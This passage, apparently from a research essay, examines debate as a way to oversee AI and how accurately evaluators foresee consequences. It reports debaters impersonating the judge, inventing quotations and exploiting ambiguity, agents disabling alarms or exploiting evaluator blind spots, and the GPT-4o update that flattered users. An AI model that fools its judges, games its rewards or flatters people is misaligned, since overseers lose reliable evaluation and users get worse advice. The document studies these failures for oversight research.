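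One application of the theorem is to give the judge a kind of foresight. Suppose Alice predicts the state of a simulated machine after about a million steps, but the judge can check only one step. Alice must also give the state at the halfway point. If her prediction is wrong, at least one half contains an error, and Bob picks a half that does. Alice then gives the midpoint of that half, and they continue. After 20 rounds they disagree about a single step, and the judge settles the whole dispute by checking it.

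### A debate about one repair

The coding agent from the earlier example shows how this might work for an action. The evaluator overlooked the delayed cost of a quick patch and gave it the highest score. Suppose the patch restarts the program whenever it runs out of memory, and two models debate it before the agent acts:

1. Alice proposes the patch because it is quick to write and will keep the program running.
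2. Bob proposes the careful repair, because the patch will lose customers' orders at the end of the month.
3. Alice replies that a restart takes five seconds and that orders wait in a queue until it finishes.
4. Bob replies that the queue holds only 100 orders, and that 400 arrived in the busiest five seconds of last month.
5. Alice says that the queue holds 1,000.

The judge opens the settings file, finds a limit of 100 and declares Bob the winner. The patch gets a low score today, although the judge didn't foresee the lost orders and may not understand the memory fault. After training on many such debates, the agent can propose repairs without a debate each time.

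But the settings file only shows the size of the queue. Alice could have accepted the limit and predicted that a large customer would leave, so fewer than 100 orders would arrive during any restart. The judge could read the customer's letters but couldn't check the order count, because next month's orders hadn't arrived yet.

### When the last claim is about the future

Irving and colleagues note that debating whether a coin landed heads is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin. A debate that ends in a prediction has the same problem until the predicted time arrives. The judge has to rely on a forecast, and training rewards whichever prediction the judge finds more plausible. The debate may still have helped, because forecasting the number of orders is easier than forecasting the whole effect of a patch, but the judge's own foresight now determines the result.

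Even a judge who can check every step can be misled when events depend partly on chance. The method of halving a simulation works only when each state fully determines the next. Otherwise, Alice can choose which random outcomes to describe. Suppose sales have an even chance of rising or falling each month, and Alice describes 20 months in which they always rise. No single month is surprising, but the whole sequence has a probability of about one in a million. Bob could describe an equally plausible sequence that ends badly, but a dishonest debater could use the same tactic against a reasonable forecast. Irving and colleagues leave open how to design a natural debate for such cases.

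They suggest ways to limit the damage. Debaters can state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater overstated it. The judge can also reward a debater who admits ignorance and shows that it is justified. This reward has to be balanced, because debate becomes useless if "nobody can know" always wins.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) recommends asking judges for probabilities. If each side's reward is the probability the judge gives its answer, a judge who finds a debate no help can say 50 per cent, and neither side gains an advantage. The debaters then learn nothing from that debate, which is better than learning something false. This protection depends on judges recognising when they don't know the answer.

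The judge could also wait to see what happens before deciding. In the 2020 discussion of myopic training, Ngo expected debates about actions to benefit greatly if the judge could refer to later outcomes. In the example, the judge would look at next month's orders. But if the agent can influence those records, waiting gives it a reason to do so, as with any hindsight feedback. Debate offers some protection, since Bob could tell the judge that a silent alarm proves nothing because the agent switched it off, but Bob would have to know this and be able to show it.

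Shah replied to Ngo that debate produces a stronger evaluator than the judge alone. The judge and Bob together evaluate Alice, and the judge and Alice together evaluate Bob, so each debater faces an evaluator that includes a model as capable as itself. This is a good answer when one debater can foresee a consequence and explain it. Debate doesn't help when neither debater can foresee the consequence, a limit it shares with amplification.

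### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

Debate can fail even on questions with definite answers. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano reported experiments in which people debated physics questions before human judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often support a wrong answer with a long argument whose error was very hard to find. The honest debater knew the conclusion was false but could say only that some step must be wrong. A dishonest debater can say the same about a long, correct argument. Barnes and Christiano called this the problem of obfuscated arguments.

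*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates obfuscation with a very large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but doesn't reveal its factors. Alice claims that the number is prime, divides the possible factors into ranges and says that no range contains a factor. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false. To identify a false one, he would have to factor the number, and no known method is fast enough if the number is large enough.

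If one step in 100 is wrong and the judge checks one step at random, the judge finds the error 1 per cent of the time. The PSPACE theorem doesn't rule out this failure, because it assumes that Bob plays perfectly and so always finds the bad step. The debaters could instead write out the entire argument for the judge to check. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a version people can check may be far too long to produce, even when the AI's own calculation is short.

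Plans are especially prone to this problem. A plan to launch a product might depend on 100 assumptions, all of them reasonable. Bob may expect it to fail because most such plans do, without being able to name the assumption that will turn out false. Barnes and Christiano distinguish knowledge that comes from step-by-step reasoning from knowledge that comes from patterns in data, and say that debate is a way to verify the first kind. A good forecaster often relies on the second. Barnes and Christiano conclude that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments small enough or robust enough to check through debate.

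### Putting a probability on each claim

In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' protocol, Alice, the prover, breaks a claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true, but he doesn't have to find the flaw. Alice chooses one subclaim to examine further, says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right, and then breaks it down too. In the last round, a person judges a small claim directly. Alice is rewarded in proportion to the size of Bob's errors, but only when she correctly identifies their direction. Bob loses whatever she gains.

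Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither debater knows which. Bob can give each subclaim a 90 per cent chance of being true and still be certain that the overall conclusion is false. Alice will probably choose a true subclaim. Bob's probability for it is off by only 0.1, so Alice gains very little by hiding the flaw.

An honest prover can be sure of winning only if Alice can correctly answer every subquestion the argument raises and the argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims create only a small doubt about the conclusion. Specifically, if each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability ρε of changing, where ρ is a modest number.

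For example, suppose two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion is that most studies find this. Here ρ is 4, so if each study has at most a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 4 per cent chance of being wrong. An argument that fails if any one of its 100 steps fails has a ρ of 100. If each step has a 1 per cent chance of failing, the argument could be certain to fail.

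When both conditions hold for nearly all questions, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that if training reaches an equilibrium, Alice answers almost all of them correctly. When the conditions don't hold, Bob can still use a limited amount of extra computation to keep a dishonest Alice from gaining much, but honest arguments that are delicate then lose too. The guaranteed reward for honesty also shrinks quickly as arguments get deeper. With ρ at 4 and three levels of subclaims, it is 1/256 on a scale where the final round is worth at most 1, so noise in training might hide it. A version from July 2026 repairs the proof by correcting the definition of stability on which the original theorem relied.

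Probabilities suit forecasts, and many forecasts rest on many pieces of weak evidence, as the drug example does. The launch plan with 100 necessary assumptions would lose, which seems right. But the theorem counts an answer as correct if it follows from people's judgments of the smallest claims. If people are wrong about whether a large customer will leave, their mistake carries through to the protocol's conclusion.

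### Do debates make judges more accurate?

In the first experiments, the debaters had a fact to reveal. Irving and colleagues had a small neural network judge which handwritten digit a picture showed after seeing only six of its pixels. When the pixels were random, the judge named the right digit 59.4 per cent of the time. When an honest debater and a liar each committed to a digit and then took turns revealing pixels, the judge chose the honest debater's digit 88.9 per cent of the time. The debaters could choose misleading pixels but couldn't fake them.

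Later experiments replaced the picture with a story the judge hadn't read. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael describes hiring half of New York University's debate team to argue over questions about such stories. Judges did significantly better than with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer, right or wrong. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues got similar results with language models as debaters. Human judges were right 88 per cent of the time, against a baseline of 60 per cent, according to a summary on the Longterm Wiki. Michael says that judges became more accurate as the debaters got better at winning.

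Those debaters could quote the story. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues also tested tasks such as mathematics and coding, where weak model judges could see the whole problem. On these tasks, debate didn't consistently beat a judge who answered the question alone. Part of the earlier success therefore came from giving the judge missing facts, which debaters can't do when the facts concern events that haven't happened yet.

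Two experiments help explain the mixed results. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had one model propose an answer to a coding or logic problem and another criticise it. Debate improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points compared with consultancy in three of five pairs of models, mostly because the judge approved fewer wrong answers. It had no detectable effect in the other two.

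In the successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's points instead of just summarising them. Further rounds of rebuttal had no measurable benefit. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but if the same pattern holds for forecasts, debate helps only when the critic predicts better than the judge and the judge has something to check. A claim about next year can easily leave the judge with nothing to check.

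In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 human judgments about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. By design, about half the judges began with a false belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued in three short turns each.

| Judge and format | Correct before | Correct after |
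|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, debate and weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |

Debate clearly helped people, but a single judge was still only a little more accurate than a coin toss. The fall for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues also asked some people about a related question that the debate hadn't covered. Accuracy rose from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent, but the statistical test gave no evidence of a real effect. This matters for training, where ideally a judge who has learned why one patch fails would also recognise the next bad one.

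Weak judges may do better when models collaborate than when they debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their disagreements step by step instead of competing. This method beat debate by 6.3 per cent on average with the weakest judges, but did slightly worse than debate with stronger ones.

A little checking is not always better than none. *limited verification can hurt debate oversight* describes debates about fictional worlds. Some judges could check a few facts by asking yes/no questions, and on average they did worse than judges who couldn't check anything. In the patch debate, a judge who checked only the length of a restart would have confirmed Alice's figure and might have sided with Alice.

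### When training rewards the winner

Debate may stop helping a judge once models are trained to win it. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Shah, tested this with mathematics problems. Alice writes a solution, Bob criticises it, and a weaker model judges whether Alice's final answer is right. One model plays both Alice and Bob, and the judge never sees the correct answers. If the judge votes for Alice six times out of eight, Alice gets a reward of 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25.

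Without Bob, Alice soon learned to fool the judge. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90 per cent of Alice's solutions contained text impersonating the judge or a critic. Accuracy peaked at 72.6 per cent and then declined while the reward kept rising. With Bob, accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent and stayed near that level. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3 per cent. The stability matters more than the two extra points of peak accuracy, because a developer without correct answers couldn't measure accuracy and so wouldn't know when to stop training.

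Bob learned to exploit the judge as well. In early runs, Bob won almost every debate by writing very long critiques, so the researchers limited them to 50 to 150 words. When they weakened the judge, Bob invented quotations and falsely accused Alice of misreading the problem. Giving Alice a rebuttal made up for much of the judge's weakness. Kenton and colleagues think models trained by debate will learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

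In a separate test, the researchers used correct answers to train Bob. Bob learned to recognise wrong solutions accurately but made slow progress in learning to convince the judge of the truth. A debater may therefore foresee a consequence correctly and still fail to convince the judge of it.

### Debates about real forecasts

The judges in all these experiments faced questions whose answers somebody already knew. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test on real forecasts, but it has no judge and no opposing sides. Three copies of a language model discussed questions from prediction markets and a second benchmark, using only documents from before the outcome. Forecasts were scored by the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the result (1 for "yes", 0 for "no"), so lower scores are better.

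| Forecast | Prediction markets | Second benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| The same probability for every question | 0.178 | 0.229 |
| Discussion, everyone reads the same documents | 0.182 | 0.243 |
| Discussion, each copy has some private documents | 0.165 | 0.221 |

The first row uses the share of questions that turned out "yes", which no forecaster would have known exactly in advance. That is still a low standard, and the ordinary discussion didn't meet it. Copies that read the same documents quickly converged, often on a mistake. Private documents gave them information they could use to correct each other. Letting the copies share reasons but not probabilities helped about as much on the prediction-market questions, but private documents were clearly better on the second benchmark.

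In most proposals for debate, the two debaters are also copies of one model with the same information. Competition gives them a reason to disagree, which Li and colleagues' copies lacked, but it gives neither of them new evidence. If both have the same mistaken view of how customers behave, Bob will have no reason to raise the objection that would correct it.

### Planning ahead to win

Debate also returns some foresight to the agents, because a debater has to plan to win. In the version of Kenton and colleagues' experiment that included a rebuttal, Alice's solution and rebuttal earned the same reward, so training favoured solutions that were easy to defend later. A debater can also carry out a multi-step reward hack within a single debate by using an ambiguous word early on and choosing its meaning after hearing the objection.

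Hubinger describes a remedy called cross-examination, in which Bob can question a copy of Alice from an earlier point in the debate. That copy answers without the later arguments that show which meaning is convenient, so its answer is more likely to expose the trick.

Irving and colleagues consider going further and scoring every statement separately, as if a different agent had made each one. This would be myopic training inside the debate, and a later agent would have no reason to defend an earlier agent's lie. But the judge would have to decide which statements in the middle of the debate were good. They compare this to asking a novice which moves in a game of Go were mistakes, when the novice can tell only who won.

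If each action has its own debate, Alice gains nothing from planning beyond the current one, as in other myopic training.

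## How accurately do evaluators predict consequences?

Approval, amplification and debate all rely on someone predicting what an action will lead to. Researchers have measured how well people and models do this by recording their predictions and later comparing them with what happened. Some of the best evidence comes from AI research, where a promising idea can fail after a few weeks of work.

### Ideas before and after the work

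Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each an idea about prompting language models. People had written 19 of the ideas, and an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the other 24. Expert reviewers had already scored the proposals. The recruits spent an average of 103 hours each carrying out their assigned ideas and wrote short papers about the results. Another 58 experts then reviewed these papers without knowing where the ideas came from.

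| Average score out of 10 | Before the work | After the work | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI ideas, effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | −1.88 |
| Human ideas, effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | −0.05 |
| AI ideas, overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | −1.98 |
| Human ideas, overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | −0.63 |

The larger fall in scores for AI ideas is statistically significant. The human ideas also ended with higher scores, but that difference could be due to chance when each idea counts as one data point.

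The early scores also barely predicted which ideas would do well. The correlation between overall scores before and after the work was −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ideas, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The true correlation could still be moderate, because there were so few ideas and disagreement among reviewers would lower the measured correlation.

Reviewers of the proposals often assumed that a method would work. One wrote that a project's value was "entirely dependent on how the experiments turn out". Reviewers of the finished papers noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements, some of which a careful reader might have foreseen. For six AI ideas, the researchers used automatic scoring instead of the planned study with human raters, but leaving those ideas out didn't change the conclusions.

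The reviewers overrated the agent's ideas much more than people's ideas, even though the agent had not been trained on their scores. Training an agent on such scores would directly reward it for widening that gap.

### Choosing the better of two ideas

An evaluator may find it easier to compare two ideas than to score one. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested such comparisons in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, using pairs of methods from published papers. Forecasters read descriptions of the methods without results and predicted which one did better on most of a set of benchmarks.

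Five experts considered each of 45 pairs about language models, spending about nine minutes each per pair. Their majority vote was right 48.9 per cent of the time, no better than chance. Choosing the most accurate expert on each topic with hindsight would have raised this to 60.0 per cent. A system combining a trained version of GPT-4.1 with a search for earlier papers was right 64.4 per cent of the time. The system got 29 pairs right and the experts got 22, so the size of its lead is uncertain. On the full set of 1,585 pairs, the system was right 77 per cent of the time.

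Training on 6,000 earlier pairs accounted for most of the difference. Without it, GPT-4.1 was close to chance even with the same search tool. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, similarly found that their small model, trained on past results, chose the better idea 77.1 per cent of the time, compared with 61.1 per cent for GPT-5. Training on past outcomes can therefore make a model much better at forecasting than its general ability would suggest.

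The evidence is weaker for new ideas. Wen and colleagues' system was right in 21 of 33 comparisons based on unpublished projects. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8 per cent of the time.

### Predicting the size of a change

In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (October 2026), Bansal, Pareja and colleagues asked five frontier models to predict a program's new score after a proposed change. For each prediction, a model received a program for a small machine-learning task, its current score and the proposed change, including the code. The researchers had AI agents make 288 changes across eight tasks and analysed 269 of them.

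The best forecaster, Claude Opus 5.5, explained 49 per cent of the variance in results (an R² of 0.49) and predicted the direction of the change correctly for 82 per cent of ideas. The weakest, Kimi K3, had an R² of 0.13 and got the direction right for 69 per cent. Accuracy also varied between tasks. Opus had an R² of 0.94 for classifying toxic comments but only 0.39 for identifying dog breeds. In one dog-breed experiment, it predicted a large loss from a change that produced a large gain.

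Bansal and colleagues report that every model underestimated large changes. When a result was 2 standard deviations above zero, Opus had predicted about 1.2 on average. A good forecaster should also underestimate extreme results, because they are partly unpredictable. A perfectly calibrated forecaster with an R² of 0.49 would have predicted about 0.98.

An evaluator needs to know what result to expect after a given forecast. The slope of 0.61 that Bansal and colleagues found gives the reverse, the forecast to expect for a given result. Dividing the R² of 0.49 by that slope gives about 0.8, so when Opus predicted a gain of 1, the actual gain averaged about 0.8, and its forecasts were somewhat too large.

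The test has other limits. The researchers asked for half of the ideas to look reasonable but make the score worse, so the mix of good and bad ideas was artificial. They also ran each idea only once, for at most 15 minutes, so some of the unexplained variance is noise that no forecaster could have predicted.

### What a forecast is worth when choosing

Bansal and colleagues estimate that the idea Opus ranks highest will achieve, on average, about 70 per cent of the best idea's gain. This figure is the square root of 0.49, which is the correlation between forecasts and results. The calculation assumes that both follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve:

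1. The best of ten ideas is on average 1.54 standard deviations better than the average idea.
2. The highest of ten forecasts is likewise 1.54 standard deviations above the average forecast.
3. With a correlation of 0.7, the idea with that forecast is on average 0.7 × 1.54 = 1.08 standard deviations better than the average idea.

Dividing 1.08 by 1.54 gives 70 per cent. The percentage is the same for a hundred ideas or a thousand, because both numbers rise in proportion.

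Both gains are relative to the average idea, which may itself make the program worse. If it does so by 1 standard deviation, the best of ten ideas improves the program by 0.54 standard deviations, but the idea with the highest forecast improves it by only 0.08, which is barely better than leaving the program alone.

### When training finds the forecaster's errors

The 70 per cent estimate assumes that the ideas don't depend on the forecasts. Training an agent on the forecasts violates this assumption because it makes ideas with high forecasts more common, whether the forecasts are high because the ideas are good or because the forecaster is wrong.

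Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster has an R² of 0.49 on ordinary ideas but also has a blind spot. One idea in 1,000 makes things worse by 2 standard deviations, while the forecaster predicts a gain of 8. The table shows the average result of choosing the idea with the highest forecast:

| Ideas compared | Result without the blind spot | Result with the blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
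| 100 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | −0.4 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | −2.0 |

The forecaster is useful for choosing among ten ideas but harmful for choosing among a thousand. An ordinary accuracy test would probably not reveal this. If forecasts of ordinary ideas vary as much as their results, the blind spot lowers the R² only from 0.49 to about 0.44. A random sample of 269 ideas would also have about a three in four chance of containing no ideas from the blind spot.

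Training can do the same damage without comparing thousands of ideas at once. An agent that tries ten ideas at a time will eventually try one in the blind spot and score 8. Training then makes similar ideas more likely. Once most of the agent's ideas are like this, its average score is close to 8 and its average result is close to −2. The forecaster would still have an R² of about 0.44 on the original ideas, so repeating the test on them wouldn't reveal the problem.

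Wen and colleagues' system shows where an agent might find such errors. They used a language model to suggest 289 features that the system might favour, such as mathematical complexity. On average, the system was right 81.3 per cent of the time when the winning idea had more of the feature, and 68.5 per cent when the losing idea did. When the feature was being tailored to a particular field, the figures were 80.6 and 62.0 per cent.

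Wen and colleagues consider the system fairly robust and suggest using it to train idea generators. But a generator trained this way could learn to make every idea look specialised. Even the 62.0 per cent may be too optimistic for such a generator, because nobody had designed those losing ideas to appeal to the system.

Other experiments have shown scores rising while results get worse, as with the shopping chatbot that satisfied customers while selling them the wrong television. But the agent may instead learn very little from an inaccurate forecaster, as happened with Heath's learned evaluators in the camera grid.

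### What companies expect from their own ideas

Businesses have a much larger record of expectations and results. In an A/B test, a company randomly shows some users the old version of a product and others a new one, then compares how the two groups behave. Microsoft alone runs 100,000 of these tests a year (Kohavi et al., 2026, *Power Analysis Is Essential*).

Teams build features because they expect them to help. Kohavi and Dmitriev (2016) describe a set of Microsoft experiments in which about a third of ideas helped, a third made no detectable difference and a third did harm. Kohavi (2022) gives success rates of 15 per cent at Bing, 10 per cent at Booking.com, Google Ads and Netflix, and 8 per cent for Airbnb's search.

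A success rate of 10 per cent doesn't mean that people predict correctly 10 per cent of the time, because a team may think an idea is worth testing even when it knows the idea will probably fail. Most effects are also smaller than 1 per cent, so a test can miss a real improvement. And companies rarely find out whether the ideas they reject would have worked.

One exception was a 2012 proposal to change how Bing displayed advertisement headlines. Kohavi and Thomke (2017) recount in *Getting the Most Out of A/B and Other Controlled Tests* that managers gave it a low priority, although it needed only a few days of an engineer's time. When Bing finally tested it, revenue rose by 12 per cent. If those managers had been training an agent on their approval, they would have discouraged it from proposing one of its best ideas.

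Measured results can be misleading too. In *Trustworthy A/B Patterns and the Winner's Curse*, Vermeer, Kohavi and colleagues (2026) tested four popular design changes in eight large experiments, with a median of 2.4 million users. All eight effects were much smaller than earlier reports had claimed. Only two were statistically significant in the expected direction, and one was in the opposite direction. The researchers think many earlier claims came from tests so small that only an exaggerated effect could be statistically significant. An evaluator who learned from those earlier reports would overestimate the effects of similar changes.

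People do slightly better than chance when they guess which version of a web page won a test. The practitioner site GoodUI analysed 70,149 such guesses and found that about 59 per cent were right. Accuracy on individual tests ranged from 13 to 94 per cent.

Results for models conflict. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (Dooskin, 2026) evaluated Gemini 3 Flash on 330 real tests for Squoosh, a company that sells predictions of this kind. The model scored 0.14 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Five months later, *Squoosh Bench* (2026) reported that the company's own model correctly classified 84 per cent of 318 past tests as a win for the old page, a win for the new page or inconclusive. Squoosh was testing its own product on experiments that had already finished, which weakens the evidence for such a large improvement.

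### Does it help to ask more people?

Averaging many forecasts can cancel out individual mistakes. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, experts forecast how 18 treatments would affect people's effort in an online experiment. Their average forecast had a correlation of 0.77 with the results and was more accurate than 96 per cent of the experts.

*Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) found that average forecasts were quite predictive across 66 research projects, although forecasters expected larger effects than the studies found. Forecasters with expertise in a field were no more accurate than others, and more confident forecasters were less accurate. An evaluator's confidence may therefore be a poor guide to which of their judgments a developer should use for training.

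Averaging helps much less when everyone makes the same mistakes. Dooskin asked 15 practitioners to predict the winners of A/B tests. They tended to agree with each other, but their predictions were no better than chance. If the average correlation between votes is ρ, then n votes contain about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent votes. Dooskin measured agreement among the practitioners at 0.53. Using this as ρ, 15 practitioners count as 15 / (1 + 14 × 0.53), or about 1.8 independent ones. A panel of 16 model votes was worth about 2.

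In one case, two panels of models voted 36 to 0 for an interactive way of introducing new users to a site, but a plain sign-up page did better. Dooskin attributes such errors to ideas about good design that the models had all learned. This supports Ngo's worry that one mistaken belief could lead evaluators to approve a series of bad actions. Adding more evaluators with the same belief would barely reduce that risk.

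### Looking further ahead

Even a completed A/B test measures only short-term effects. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a study of online platforms, reports that most experiments last two weeks or less. The companies care more about effects over a quarter or a year, but waiting that long is usually impractical, so they extrapolate from the short-term results. They seldom get as clean a check on their one-year predictions as on their two-week predictions, which they can test thousands of times.

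Forecasting is generally harder the further away the event is. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) compared language models with prediction markets at different times before the outcome, and both were generally more accurate closer to it, when more information was available. Some models beat the market at longer range, but the market reacted faster to late news and was more accurate in the final hours.

AI systems have recently caught up with some of the best human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* put the best model's average squared error at 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The institute expected models to match superforecasters in late 2026. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several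 systems were already statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

The comparison involves some extrapolation, because the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024. Most of the evidence also concerns the near future. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* notes that the questions settled so far tend to be short-range and data-rich, while longer-range ones are still open. Good Judgment has an interest in the comparison because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but it is right that nobody can score a five-year forecast after a few months.

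Some questions also come with a prediction market's price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined the 527 forecasters that the benchmark had tested by August 2026 and found that none had reliably beaten the price it was given, after allowing for the number tested. A system can therefore score well on these questions by staying close to the market price. An evaluator judging an agent's next action usually has no such price to start from.

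### From forecasting to training

Forecasting benchmarks mostly test predictions of what will happen, but an evaluator has to predict how one action's results will differ from another's. Suppose an evaluator expects sales of 1,050 after one change to a shop and 1,055 after another, and the actual results would be 1,000 and 1,005. Both forecasts are off by 50, but the evaluator still prefers the better change. If the actual results would instead be 1,052 and 1,050, the forecasts are much more accurate, but the evaluator prefers the worse change. A good forecasting record is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for approving the right actions.

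The size of the decision also affects accuracy. The reviewers in Si and colleagues' study judged whole projects from proposals, while an agent's evaluator might judge one edit at a time, ask questions and use AI assistants. These differences should make a faulty edit easier to spot, but they may not make it easier to predict how much the edit will matter in a year.

All these studies also used outcomes that people had agreed to measure, such as benchmark scores or purchases. They don't directly estimate how well evaluators foresee effects that nobody records, such as a program becoming harder for the next engineer to understand.

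An agent can learn from judgments that are individually unreliable. Suppose an evaluator compares careful repairs with quick patches and is right only 60 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, there is about a 97 per cent chance that the careful repairs will win most of 100 comparisons, so training will usually favour them. But if the evaluator doesn't know that quick patches cause trouble later, they will make the same mistake in nearly every comparison, and more comparisons will only teach the agent to prefer the patch.

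## What happens when the evaluator cannot foresee the harm?

What an agent learns from an evaluator's mistake depends less on the mistake's size than on whether it affects some actions more than others.

### Which errors change what an agent learns

For an action a, let v(a) be its true value and f(a) the evaluator's forecast, which serves as the training score. The evaluator's error is

e(a) = v(a) − f(a)

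The error is negative when the evaluator overrates the action. Training with a one-step horizon compares actions by their forecasts, and two forecasts differ by

f(a) − f(b) = [v(a) − v(b)] − [e(a) − e(b)]

If both actions have the same error, the last bracket is zero and the better action still gets the higher score. The coding agent's three options show the difference:

| | A: patch quickly | B: repair carefully | C: disable alarm | Highest |
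|---|---|---|---|---|
| True total | −2 | 3 | −8 | B |
| Score if the evaluator misses a cost of 6 in every option | 4 | 9 | −2 | B |
| Score if the errors are −6, 0 and −7 | 4 | 3 | −1 | A |

The evaluator in the last row makes smaller errors on average, yet only that evaluator leads the agent to choose the patch. The middle row is a case of neglect, because the company still pays the cost of 6 that the evaluator missed, but training doesn't push the agent towards it. In the last row, the agent learns to patch because the evaluator overrates patching, which is exploitation even if the agent doesn't intend it. Independent random errors cause neither neglect nor exploitation, because they average out.

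A simple model shows how quickly overrating can grow. Suppose training makes each action more common at a rate proportional to how far its score exceeds the average. The average of any quantity then changes in proportion to its covariance with the score, which measures how far the two rise and fall together. For the error, this is

Cov(f, e) = Cov(v, e) − Var(e)

Var(e) is the variance of the error among the actions the agent tries. If the error is the same for all of them, both terms are zero. If it varies but is unrelated to true value, the first term is zero and the average error falls, so overrated actions become more common.

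For example, suppose true value has a variance of 4, the error has a variance of 1, and the two are uncorrelated. True value then improves at a rate of 4 and the score at a rate of 5, so a fifth of the apparent progress is overrating, which someone watching only the score cannot detect. True value gets worse only if forecasts and true values are negatively correlated among the actions the agent tries.

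### Four ways to miss a harm

Sometimes the agent knows about a harm and the evaluator doesn't, as with the crack in the bridge. Training rewards driving across, and the agent gains nothing by mentioning the crack. An agent that just takes the shorter route neglects the harm. An agent that has learned which facts evaluators tend to lack can actively exploit those gaps by looking for options whose harms evaluators will miss. Both agents get the same score, because the score depends only on what the evaluator expected.

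Sometimes nobody can foresee the harm. A new file format might slowly corrupt records in a way that no engineer or model has seen before. When training rewards the format's speed, the agent usually neglects the corruption. But if the fastest settings also corrupt the most records, rewarding speed makes corruption more common, just as it would if the agent had planned it. The loss appears two years later, outside the one-step horizon.

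Harm can also build up from steps that are almost harmless alone. Suppose each shortcut in a program saves work worth 0.5 points, but n shortcuts together do 0.01n² points of harm because each makes the others harder to repair. An evaluator who judges every shortcut as if it were the first sees 0.01 points of harm and gives a score of 0.49. After 100 shortcuts, the scores add up to 49, while the true total is 50 − 100 = −50. From the 26th onwards, each shortcut does more harm than good. This is neglect, since the agent gains nothing from the accumulated damage. To catch it, the evaluator needs to know how many shortcuts came before, more than it needs a better forecast of what the next one will do.

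Finally, the agent's own output can change what the evaluator expects, as when the shopping chatbot told customers that an unsuitable television would suit them. This is the most direct form of exploitation, since the agent can create the error with its words and doesn't have to find an existing blind spot. Training rewards whatever wording raises the evaluator's forecast most, and the score rises as the advice gets worse.

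### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Users give such ratings before they find out how the advice turns out, and OpenAI acknowledges that the ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers. A model can easily vary how much it agrees, so training selects for this kind of error. Each of the update's changes had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The developers' own decisions may therefore have been another case of individually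 harmless steps that caused harm in combination.

OpenAI's checks before release didn't stop the sycophantic model. Results on standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. But OpenAI judged that trial by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so the trial could largely repeat the error made in training. No test before release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI overruled them because the other results were positive.

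OpenAI admitted in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Its fuller explanation is only an early assessment and reports no experiment that removed one change at a time, so the thumbs ratings' share of the blame is unknown. The problem was also fairly easy to catch. The flattery was obvious, and OpenAI recognised it about two days after the rollout finished. A model that made people slightly more dependent each month might not have attracted attention.

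### What people rate highly and what happens later

Experiments have found the same gap between ratings and effects. In one from *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants read AI answers about hypothetical conflicts with other people. Those who read sycophantic answers rated their quality 0.63 points higher than other participants rated theirs, and were 0.82 points more inclined to return to the AI. They were also 2.08 points more convinced that they were in the right and 1.34 points less willing to repair the conflict. Training on the quality ratings would reward the sycophantic answers. However, the participants reported intentions about imagined situations, and people may behave differently in real ones.

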